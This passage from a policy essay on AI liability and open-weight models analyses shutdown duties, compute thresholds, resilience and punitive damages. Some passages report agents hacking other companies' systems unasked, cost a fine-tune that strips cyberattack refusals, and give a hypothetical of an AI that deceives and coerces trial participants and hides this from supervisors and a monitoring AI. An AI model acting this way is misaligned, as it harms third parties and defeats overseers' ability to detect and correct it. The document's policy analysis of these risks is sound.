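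Supporters of this view need a way to deal with attackers whom punishment does not deter. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to stay widely available whatever governments do. They therefore want society to become more resilient to misuse, and describe resilience as the most neglected part of managing AI risks.

### How liability affects open developers

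After releasing a model's weights, an open developer cannot close an attacker's account or improve a filter, so a court would mostly judge it on its care before release. But its exposure to liability has no obvious end, because someone could use a downloaded copy ten years later, with tools that did not exist when the developer tested the model. Retiring a closed model largely ends the danger from it. An insurer could also require a closed developer to fix a weakness before renewing its policy, whereas a weakness in an open model would remain in every copy already downloaded.

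Developers of open models also have less ability to pass the cost of liability on to users. Suppose misuse of a model leads to $40 million a year in expected damages. A closed developer with 20 million subscribers can cover this by charging each of them $2 more a year. A developer that gives the same model away has nobody to charge, and other companies may earn the revenue from hosting it. If the free model is worth $500 million a year to its users, the public loses far more than it gains when liability stops the release. If it is worth only $10 million, stopping the release benefits the public. The developer's costs and revenue are the same in both cases, which is the best economic argument for treating open models differently. But this argument supports a subsidy as much as an exemption from liability, since a grant could reward useful releases while liability still gave the developer a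 reason to test for danger.

Many open developers profit indirectly, for example by releasing a model to attract customers to a cloud service. This could affect their liability under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of carelessness. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a university's model would probably qualify, but a cloud company's might not. A company that builds exempt software into a product it sells is still liable for defects in that product.

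### A shutdown duty and a downloaded model

California's legislators had to limit SB 1047's shutdown duty to model copies the developer controlled, and Congress now faces the same problem. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reports that the House bill followed a hack by a "rogue model". After the same incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to include language on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. A shutdown duty suits such cases because the developer can switch off a model that it runs itself.

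Suppose instead that a developer publishes a model's weights, 40,000 people download them within days, and the government then orders a shutdown. The developer can turn off its own service, take down its download page, ask other sites to remove their copies and revoke the license. Hospitals and universities will probably comply, but a ransomware gang will not. A built-in off switch would not help much either, because the weights are a file of numbers and the user chooses the program that runs them. If that program had to contact the developer before starting, the gang could delete the check.

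Developers cannot control copies of a model once its weights are public, so requiring them to control every copy would effectively ban open release. Limiting the duty to their own copies would leave everyone else's uncovered. Developers can get part of the protection that control provides by first running a new model as a closed service for several months, then publishing the weights only if they find nothing alarming.

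Export controls run into the same difficulty. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the June directive to Anthropic required a license before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could access its two models. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. It could not have done so if it had already published the weights. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints.

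### Exemptions and thresholds

The EU's AI Act has the best-known exemption for open models. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. A developer is exempt from both duties if it publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a license that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

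The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations does. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks, whether or not the weights are public. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher, so an open model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls outside that law but still loses the European exemption.

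California and New York have no exemption for open models, but their thresholds exempt small developers. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) cites estimates that at least 30 models had passed the European computing threshold by June 2025, that only a handful had passed the American one, and that 239 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030. Without adjustment, a threshold that now covers a few rich companies could eventually cover many smaller ones. A House bill, H.R. 8094, would also cover models with more than 10 million monthly downloads, according to LegisLetter's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*. An open model with that many downloads would be covered regardless of how much computing its developer used.

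SB 53 treats publishing a frontier model's weights as a form of deployment, so the developer must publish the same transparency report as for a closed model. The law does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. Its security requirement covers only unreleased weights, because anyone can already download released ones.

The July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act is more explicit about open models. If a company first sold access to a model and later released its weights, the release could count as a "substantial modification" that required a new public report, including any new assessment of catastrophic risk. This is sensible because safeguards that work on the company's servers may not work on someone else's. The developer would also have to report an incident involving an open model once it learned of it, but would not have to monitor other people's computers.

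Licensed assessors would judge whether the expected benefits of a model from one of the largest developers outweighed its catastrophic risk. A developer of an open model could therefore cite free use by the public as a benefit. It would have more trouble arguing that a rival's open model already provided the same dangerous information, because the July text excludes public information only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model". The developer could respond that another part of the bill counts only weapons assistance "that is not publicly available", and that a rival's free model might already have made such assistance public. Congress should settle whether information from another open model counts as public before a developer has to decide whether to publish its own.

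An exemption based only on openness would encourage developers worried about lawsuits over a dangerous model to publish its weights, which would remove their last means of stopping misuse. The European approach avoids this by ending the exemption when the risk becomes serious, although it relies partly on training computation, a crude measure of risk.

### Responsibility for a fine-tuned model

Suppose a developer trains an open model with 2 × 10^26 operations. A startup retrains it with another 10^22 operations, removing its refusals to help with cyberattacks. The retraining costs about $14,000, at $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The rules and proposals differ on who is responsible for the new version.

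Dean Ball's draft statute makes anyone who fine-tunes a model the developer of the new version. The European Commission's guidelines set a threshold for this as a proportion of the computation used to train the original model, while the American laws mostly use fixed amounts of computation.

| Rule or proposal | When the fine-tuner takes on a developer's duties | Result for the startup |
|---|---|---|
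| EU guidelines | When retraining uses more than about a third of the original computation | No duties |
| SB 1047, final text | At 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million | No duties; the original developer remains responsible |
| SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act | When it has itself used more than 10^26 operations | Apparently no duties |
| H.R. 8094 | After significant changes to the model | Probably has to publish its own disclosures |
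| Ball's draft | After any fine-tuning | Counts as the developer of the new version |

The computing thresholds protect small companies that adapt a model for harmless purposes, such as summarizing medical notes. But they don't cover the startup, because removing safeguards takes so little computation. Ball's definition would cover it, along with every hobbyist who teaches a model to write in a particular style, so its fairness depends on how light a developer's duties are. A better rule might depend on whether the fine-tuner knowingly removed a safeguard against catastrophic misuse. The original developer would still be responsible for releasing a model whose safeguards were so easy to remove.

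### Public computing, grants and purchasing

Governments can also help people build open models. When Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025, he revived SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster at the University of California, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). Wiener said the state needed to "democratize AI development". Under the enacted law, a group of experts will design the cluster, but only if the legislature provides the money.

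The federal counterpart is the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program of the National Science Foundation. It gives researchers access to computing, data and models that agencies and companies contribute.

Public computing on this scale would not produce frontier models, because a cluster of 1,000 of the chips in the fine-tuning example would need about eight years to perform 10^26 operations. But the cluster could repeat the startup's retraining in about seven hours, so it would be useful for studying how easily safeguards can be removed, or for adapting existing models to medicine and science. Universities would still depend on companies to release the large models.

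Grants could fund open model releases and, unlike an exemption from liability, could come with conditions. A government might fund a model only if the developer let outside testers try to remove the model's safeguards before release. It could attach similar conditions when buying services that run on open models. These purchases would also give developers some of the income they forgo by distributing their models for free.

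### American policy since July 2025

The Trump administration strongly supported open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It argued that they help startups avoid dependence on one supplier and serve organizations with data too sensitive to send to a vendor. It also wanted American open models to become standards abroad. The administration left developers to decide whether to release their models, and promised better access to computing, a permanent version of the national research resource and efforts to get small businesses to adopt open models.

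Officials alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring of 2026 responded mainly by tightening control over closed models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the voluntary testing framework presented to companies in August would not apply to open models. It relies on three unnamed sources because the White House had not published the framework. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open models from American companies. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), which draws on American press reports, adds that exempt models might face review later if there were a breakthrough in their capabilities.

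The exemption was easier to defend while open models were well behind, as Dahlkamp and colleagues described them. By October, it was doubtful that they still were. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judged that GLM-5.3, an open model, had reached the capability level that had caused the alarm about Mythos. However much harm followed, a framework based on danger would presumably test an American model of the same ability, whether or not its weights were public.

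Officials have not clearly turned against open models. In August, the White House left open-weight AI off a list of 15 critical technologies that included cryptocurrency, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026). The omission does not restrict open models, but it fits poorly with the Action Plan's enthusiasm for them. Congress may matter more. Each of the three main federal bills in December would let the government block dangerous models, and so could end the special treatment of open models unless its sponsors added an exception.

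### Laws aimed at users and deployers

Use-based regulation applies to what someone does with a model, whoever built it. Fraud, for example, is a crime whether or not the criminal uses a model to commit it. Legislators have also written laws for new kinds of harm. Pennsylvania made it a crime to create and distribute a fake digital likeness with intent to defraud, and Rhode Island restricted undisclosed political deepfakes in the 90 days before an election.

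Sexton cites the federal Take It Down Act as an example. The act makes it a crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent, and Sexton praises it for holding perpetrators accountable without placing impractical restrictions on the tools they use. But the act also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress evidently did not think punishing perpetrators was enough, so it also imposed a duty on companies that the government could identify and fine.

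Use-based laws work best against deployers, the businesses that use a model. If a bank uses an open model to judge loan applications, it must still obey laws against discrimination and tell rejected applicants why. Regulators know where the bank is, it has money to pay fines, and it can test the model on its own applicants, which the developer cannot do. The July FRONTIER Act would leave state laws of this kind in place, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

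The hospital's attackers are much harder to deter. Suppose the police catch one ransomware attacker in 100 and the sentence is ten years. The expected punishment is about five weeks in prison, and doubling the sentence adds only about five more weeks. An attacker in a country that refuses to extradite can ignore either sentence, as can a terrorist who expects to die. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026) finds that policy has not kept pace with the spread of open AI among malicious groups.

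Punishing users also fails when a model acts on its own, as the accounting firm's agent did, because hacking laws generally require a person to have intended the break-in. Sexton wants humans to bear ultimate responsibility for their use of AI agents. A rule for deployers could do this by requiring the firm to limit its agent's internet access. That would help if the firm had been careless, but not if the agent had found a way around reasonable limits. Xinhua notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted that their models broke into other companies' systems during training. The developer was the only user in those cases, so applying a law aimed at careless users would mean holding the developer liable.

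Supporters of use-based rules can reply that an attack usually involves people other than the attacker. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. For example, a website that distributes models could remove versions advertised for hacking. This is a good reason to regulate others besides the attacker, but the Belfer Center includes developers among them.

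### Resilience

Resilience measures are meant to limit the damage from misuse, whichever model the attacker used. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the example of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. A request to a model for a persuasive email does not show whether the user is a criminal or a salesperson. Email filters and browser warnings come later, when there is more evidence of fraud, and they work on messages written by any model or by a person.

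The most obvious defense against attacks on software is to fix flaws faster. Someone has to find the flaw, the software's maintainers have to write and test a repair, and every hospital that uses the software has to install it. AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster. Lambert describes how the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from visitors using the Firefox browser. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the site, and Firefox's maintainers could prevent the theft by repairing the browser.

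A published software patch can show attackers where the flaw was. If attackers need two days to turn the patch into an attack and a hospital takes 60 days to install it, the hospital is exposed for 58 days. Installing patches within a week would reduce that to five days, but it would require staff, spare equipment and software suppliers who could test patches quickly. Small hospitals often lack all of these.

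Defenders can also get a head start. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to a small group of partners, and in July the White House launched a clearinghouse with private companies to deal with software flaws. With open release, attackers and defenders get the model on the same day, unless the developer shares it privately with defenders first.

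The June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American AI Act* (2026) included support for people who maintain critical open-source software, many of them volunteers. The July FRONTIER Act kept the draft's rules for developers but dropped this provision. Because the provision restricts nobody, it would have been one of the least controversial ways to reduce the risk from open models.

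Biological weapons require different defenses. A terrorist with instructions for making a virus still needs the material, and could get it by ordering synthetic DNA. Suppliers can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check the customer's identity. But a terrorist could use a supplier that does not screen, divide an order among several companies, or make the DNA with a laboratory machine. In 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed them, and the software's suppliers then improved it. The Action Plan proposed that institutions with federal research funding use only suppliers that screen. That would not cover privately funded customers, so requiring every supplier and machine maker to screen would cover more customers.

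These defenses need money before any disaster. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. Some of the money may come from charity. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion for "societal resilience". But hospitals cannot count on such gifts, and without them they would have to pay for protection against dangers that developers helped to create. Congress could instead charge developers a levy. A tax on each sale, like the one on vaccines, would miss models that developers give away, so the levy would have to be based on AI spending, which the FRONTIER Act already uses to sort companies into tiers.

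## The case for keeping developer liability

Under liability, a developer pays according to the harm it does, whereas a levy based on AI spending would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one of the same size. This difference is the core of the case for keeping liability. The best-known version of the argument is in Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil wants tort law, the law of civil suits for injury, to be the main way of governing AI, with other rules filling the gaps, which is more than many defenders of liability ask for.

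### Making developers bear the risk

A developer that releases a model collects the revenue, while people who never bought anything from it, such as patients at a hospital that uses the model, bear part of the risk. Economists call this a negative externality, and their usual remedy is to make whoever creates the risk pay for it. A tax works well for carbon dioxide because each ton does about the same damage and nobody can trace one flood to one power station. For AI, Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that nobody can say how much risk a particular decision by a developer adds, but investigators have a better chance of tracing an injury to a particular model, which favors lawsuits over a tax.

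Liability also doesn't require agreement in advance about how dangerous AI is. Regulators who write safety rules or approve models have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and experts disagree about whether catastrophe is likely or far-fetched. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, points out that liability grows with the harm that occurs. A legislator who thinks the danger is imaginary can therefore support it, expecting that developers will rarely have to pay. This slightly overstates the case, because a developer would have legal costs even if it won every lawsuit.

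The developer also knows more than any regulator about how to make its model safer. Suppose one of its engineers invents a way to catch agents that break into other companies' systems. The method would cost $5 million a year and prevent $20 million a year in expected harm. No rule requires it, because no official has heard of it. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would adopt it to save money.

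A developer liable only for negligence might not develop new safeguards, because a jury is unlikely to find it unreasonable to lack a safeguard that no rival has. This is one of Weil's reasons for preferring strict liability. Weil also thinks courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. Weil likewise expects them to ask whether a developer used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the model at all.

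Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, disputes this account of the law. Courts have said that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it knows is too dangerous for anyone to take, and they could treat AI models the same way. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan is probably right about releasing a dangerous model, but negligence law still gives little reason to adopt the engineer's invention.

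Finally, liability compensates people who are harmed. A fine for a late incident report goes to the state, and an audit does nothing for a family whose relative has already died. Of the alternatives, only a compensation fund would pay that family, and none of the main proposals for frontier AI includes one.

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, add that many courts in 50 states are harder for an industry to influence than a single agency. They also note that a company that has broken a safety rule without the regulator noticing still has to worry about a victim's lawyer finding out. But they would choose regulation over lawsuits if they could have only one, mostly because of what lawsuits can't do about very large harms.

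### A developer that cannot pay

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $500 billion in harm. A precaution costing $2 billion a year would cut the chance to 0.5 percent. Expected harm would fall from $5 billion a year to $2.5 billion, so society would avoid $2.5 billion in expected harm each year at a cost of $2 billion.

Because of the judgment-proof problem, the developer considers only the $50 billion that it could lose itself. The precaution would cost $2 billion and reduce the developer's expected loss from $500 million to $250 million, so the developer declines to take it.

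Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability here. Under strict liability, a disaster ruins the developer whether or not it took the precaution, so the precaution benefits the developer only by making a disaster less likely. Under negligence, the precaution also gives the developer a defense. If a jury were certain to accept that defense, taking the precaution would remove the developer's entire $500 million expected loss. That would double the incentive, but it would still cover only a quarter of the precaution's cost. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence, unlike strict liability, lets a company's lawyers argue for better testing on the grounds that it would help in court.

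Liability can even make a developer more reckless after a disaster. A company waiting for a verdict that will probably bankrupt it has little left to lose, and might rush out a risky new model to try to earn enough to survive. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection".

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe, while they still can. When a model causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused an enormous one, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

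In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from its human supervisors and from a second AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. That amount is divided among the participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

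That award covers the whole risk only if a lawsuit like this one was certain to follow. If the chance of such a lawsuit had been one in five, the award would have to be $10 billion for the developer's expected payment to be $2 billion.

The same method can change the $50 billion developer's decision. Of the $500 billion in possible harm, the developer could not pay $450 billion, and a 1 percent chance of that unpaid harm has an expected cost to society of $4.5 billion a year. Suppose warning cases occur in one year out of five and the precaution would halve their frequency too. If each case brings $22.5 billion in punitive damages, the developer expects to pay $4.5 billion a year without the precaution and $2.25 billion with it. Together with the $250 million saving from before, the precaution saves the developer $2.5 billion a year. This equals society's gain and is enough for the developer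 to buy the precaution.

American courts could not easily do this now. They award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the 2024 paper, says there is no precedent for basing the amount on a harm that never occurred, and that judges could not make an exception for AI alone. The closest precedent may be *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages of 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions.

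Weil therefore expects the change to come from legislation. But even if a legislature abolished the recklessness requirement, the awards could still be unconstitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards would be valid if they were much more than nine times the compensation, and Weil's is 200 times. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, a group that would include nearly all the victims of an imagined catastrophe. A statute that announced the formula in advance would at least give developers fair notice. Weil also suggests sending part of the money to an AI safety fund, which would make the participants' $20 million look less like a windfall.

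### When no warning comes first

The remedy works only if warning cases are fairly common, because a court can't collect more than the developer has. If warning cases occurred in only one year out of 25, a court would have to collect $112.5 billion in each, but the developer could pay only $50 billion.

| Rule | Expected yearly loss without the precaution | Expected yearly loss with it | Does the developer spend $2 billion? |
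|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion | No, it saves $0.25 billion |
| Negligence, if the precaution is a complete defense | $0.5 billion | Nothing | No, it saves $0.5 billion |
| Strict liability and punitive damages, with a warning case one year in 5 | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | Yes, it saves $2.5 billion |
| Strict liability and punitive damages, with a warning case one year in 25 | $2.5 billion | $1.25 billion | No, it saves $1.25 billion |

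With these numbers, the remedy works only if warning cases are at least seven times as likely as the catastrophe. Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that the remedy fails if warning cases are unlikely. Its success depends on whether the developer expects such cases.

Whether smaller harms will lead to lawsuits before a catastrophe probably depends on the danger. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and a German website in 2026 suggest that models acting without permission will often do small damage before they do great damage. This is less likely with biological weapons, because the first sign that a model's safeguards were too weak might be an epidemic. Weil notes that the harm in the clinical trial example could have been much greater if the system had concealed its faults until it had a bigger opportunity. A system that did so would be the most dangerous kind, and it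 would lead to no lawsuit beforehand.

A developer might also prevent the small harms that serve as warnings without preventing the disaster. For example, it could stop its model from working on clinical trials but leave the model's tendency to deceive supervisors unchanged. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. This limit is sensible, but the jury would have to answer another difficult technical question to apply it.

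### Pricing a disaster that did not happen

In the clinical trial, the right award depends on the 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe. If the developer's experts put that chance at 0.02 percent and the participants' experts put it at 2 percent, the right award is somewhere between $200 million and $20 billion.

Weil has two replies. The first is that anyone trying to reduce AI risk has to estimate it, at least implicitly, to know which measures are worth their cost. The second is that a jury makes its estimate later than a regulator does, with a failed system to examine and experts from both sides to explain it. The first reply is weaker because a jury needs a more precise estimate than a regulator does. A regulator deciding whether to require a $10 million test needs to know only whether the test would prevent more than $10 million in harm, but a jury has to name a figure, and an estimate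 that is ten times too high makes the award ten times too high.

The experts may not be independent either. Ramakrishnan suspects that many who used to work for frontier developers still hold shares in them. Compulsory insurance, which Weil also favors, would at least give part of the job of estimating risk to insurers, who lose money if they underestimate it.

### Causation, delay and silence

Most lawsuits over AI will not involve a catastrophe, but plaintiffs will still have to show who caused the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses a model to steal someone's bank password. The victim may never learn that AI was involved. Open models make harm harder to trace because nobody keeps a central record of how people use them. Ramakrishnan notes that, perversely, a developer may be safer from lawsuits if it releases a model openly, even though this is riskier.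 Under negligence, however, a jury could count that choice against the developer.

If the family proves that a developer was careless in skipping a test, it must also show that the test would have prevented the death. Weil thinks the opacity of AI models will often make that impossible. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened, a judge or jury could infer that the act caused it.

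Lawsuits are also slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and most cases settle without producing a ruling that other companies can learn from. Weil answers that the expectation of liability changes behavior, so a legislature should announce the rules before the first case. That would help, but it would not deter a developer that sincerely believes its model is harmless. That developer ignores the threat of damages and releases first, so the most optimistic developer sets the pace for the rest.

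Liability does not cover some other harms at all. Judges sometimes limit liability because a loss is so large, and a voter misled by AI-written propaganda has no injury to sue over. Weil accepts that lawsuits do little about elections, government use of AI, or foreign developers with no assets in the country where the harm occurs.

Ramakrishnan's most worrying objection is that liability discourages developers from looking for danger. An internal memo estimating a 1 percent chance of disaster could save lives if the company acts on it, but it could also become the main evidence against the company in court. Strict liability would not solve this, because evidence that a company knew of a risk would still increase damages. Weil's remedy might make the problem worse, since a developer facing a $22.5 billion award for a near miss would have a strong reason to conceal it.

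Legislatures could reduce the temptation. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages if a developer that harmed someone did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or did not hire independent investigators. Directors who did not hire independent investigators could be personally liable after a catastrophe. But Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough, and has become more skeptical of relying on lawsuits. In a 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan called tort law the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 such capabilities were emerging, and Ramakrishnan concluded that government officials or independent experts must be able to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

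These objections are convincing reasons not to make liability the centerpiece of AI policy, but they are much weaker reasons to abolish liability altogether. For example, barring lawsuits does not help a victim who struggles to prove causation.

### Bills that would add liability

Several recent bills would make it easier to sue. Rhode Island's SB 358, which Weil helped design, addresses cases like the one in which an accounting firm's agent breaks into a hospital unasked. The family would have to show that the agent's conduct would have been a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable, however careful it had been. Some torts require a mental state, such as intent. If a jury would infer that state from the same conduct by a person, the bill would let the jury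 presume that the AI system had it too, unless the developer showed otherwise.

On March 18, 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), the bill would let people sue developers for negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty. Plaintiffs could claim for physical injury, financial loss, damaged reputation and psychological distress. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", they would not have to show that a better one existed.

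Blackburn's draft would also make developers and deployers jointly liable. If a jury found the accounting firm 30 percent at fault and the firm went bankrupt, the patient's family could collect the whole award from the developer. Under the several liability that a16z prefers, the family would lose that 30 percent. The draft would void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, and it would preserve general injury law. These changes would mostly help people with ordinary injuries, because they wouldn't make a developer any more able to pay for a $500 billion disaster.

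In response to the break-ins of 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Criminal penalties could deter people whom damages don't, because an executive of a bankrupt company can still go to prison. They would also give employees another reason not to write down what they know.

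Trahan's CLAIM Act, a House draft released on October 7, would help third parties sue. They need this help most because, unlike customers, they cannot switch to a rival. Trahan is also a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, and so evidently sees lawsuits as an addition to federal oversight. Also on October 7, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee announced a separate plan for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. More bills are likely, since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) includes company liability among the party's plans for the new Congress.

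### Which alternatives need liability to go

Most of the alternatives work alongside lawsuits, several make lawsuits more effective, and insurance depends on liability. Published safety plans and incident reports give victims evidence and partly counter developers' temptation to stay silent. LawAI argues that transparency rules would also help private companies write better contracts. Standards and audits give juries a benchmark for judging a developer's conduct. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that even voluntary standards can matter in court, because judges ask what a reasonable company would do, not only what most companies do.

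Government approval is compatible with developer liability if the statute says so. Courts normally treat obeying a regulation as evidence of care that a victim can try to rebut. Governments can support open models without granting immunity by rewarding useful releases with grants, or with the tax credits and prizes that Weil also suggests. Punishing people who misuse AI leaves victims' claims against developers intact unless the law also presumes that only the user is responsible.

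Uniform national rules could preserve or weaken developer liability. The July FRONTIER Act would leave general injury law in place. Stan reports that the September Senate draft would create a federal duty of care but also override state AI laws. The draft's effect on victims would depend on whether they could sue under the federal duty and whether the override covered ordinary negligence claims.

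Only the immunity proposals require removing liability. These are Illinois's SB 3444, the original version of California's SB 813, Ball's certification scheme, and the White House's shield for misuse if courts read it broadly. Caps on damages and presumptions of care would weaken liability without removing it, because victims could still sue but would recover less or win less often.

Van der Merwe and colleagues do not rule out immunity for developers that meet safety standards, but they warn that it could freeze those standards in place because a protected company has little reason to do more than the law requires. A safe harbor written in 2024 might have required tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons or malicious software. A developer that passed them would have had no legal reason to check whether its agents might break into other companies' systems without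 being told to, as some agents did two years later.

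## Evidence on innovation and cost

No court has yet held a frontier developer liable for a catastrophe, so economists cannot directly measure how the threat of liability affects AI research. They have measured how liability affected innovation in medical devices, small aircraft and American manufacturing in general. In these industries, more liability sometimes reduced innovation, as critics of developer liability often assume it will, and sometimes increased it.

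### Where liability raised research

Some of the earliest evidence goes against critics of liability. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s, using insurance costs to measure liability. At the average level of liability, firms spent 15 percent more on research relative to their size, so a firm that would otherwise have spent 4 percent of its sales on research would have spent about 4.6 percent. The extra research went more into products than into manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits. At very high levels of liability, research fell.

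The comparison may not show that liability caused the research, because inventive firms may make riskier products and so pay more for insurance. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) used a better test, which relied on American states changing their laws at different times. Some states capped the damages that patients could win from doctors for pain and suffering. Between 1985 and 2005, these caps were associated with about 14 percent fewer patents for medical instruments, mostly after a delay of five years. If liability held back innovation, the caps should have led to more patents.

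Galasso and Luo argue that doctors who fear lawsuits buy equipment that makes mistakes less likely. When a cap reduces that fear, doctors buy less of this equipment and inventors have less reason to develop it. The patent data fit this explanation. Patenting fell most in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopedics, and only a little in dentistry and optics. It did not change for non-medical measuring instruments, which the caps should not have affected. The caps also did not significantly affect the most valuable fifth of medical patents, measured by citations from later patents, so liability does not seem to have produced more breakthroughs.

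The doctors in this study faced the lawsuits, and other people made most of the instruments. The closest AI parallel is therefore a hospital that must pay for harm caused by a model it uses. Such a hospital would pay more for a safer model, which would give developers a reason to build one. This supports a16z's preference for user liability better than the firm's own analogies do, but it works only for users who care about being sued, so it would not lead a ransomware gang to choose a model with good safeguards.

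### What happens during a lawsuit

The threat of being sued may encourage research even if an actual lawsuit interrupts it. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) covers 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was fighting a large group of lawsuits over one kind of device, it was about 40 percent less likely to seek federal permission for a new device of that kind. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. Rivals making the same kind of device also slowed down, but by less.

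Firms did not introduce fewer products of other kinds or slow their patenting, and new product introductions recovered soon after the lawsuits ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer, in that a smaller share of their reported problems involved death or injury. Part of the delay may come from legal advice, since a plaintiff's lawyer can present a safer redesign as evidence that the old design was defective.

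A frontier developer would find it harder to limit the damage to one product. A device company that stops work on hip implants can still sell heart valves, but most of a frontier developer's products run on the same few models. Seven years is also longer than ChatGPT has existed. A developer that followed its lawyers' advice to avoid safety improvements for that long would be selling a dangerous, obsolete model, so in practice it would have to keep updating and accept the legal risk. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by barring plaintiffs from using later safety improvements as proof of an earlier defect, as many courts already do.

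### The suppliers who stopped selling

The critics' best evidence comes from companies that sold plastics and silicone to makers of medical implants. DuPont and other large chemical companies sold these materials to many industries and told implant makers that testing the implants was not the suppliers' job. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in the implants and could afford to pay damages. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Many suppliers responded by refusing to sell to any implant maker.

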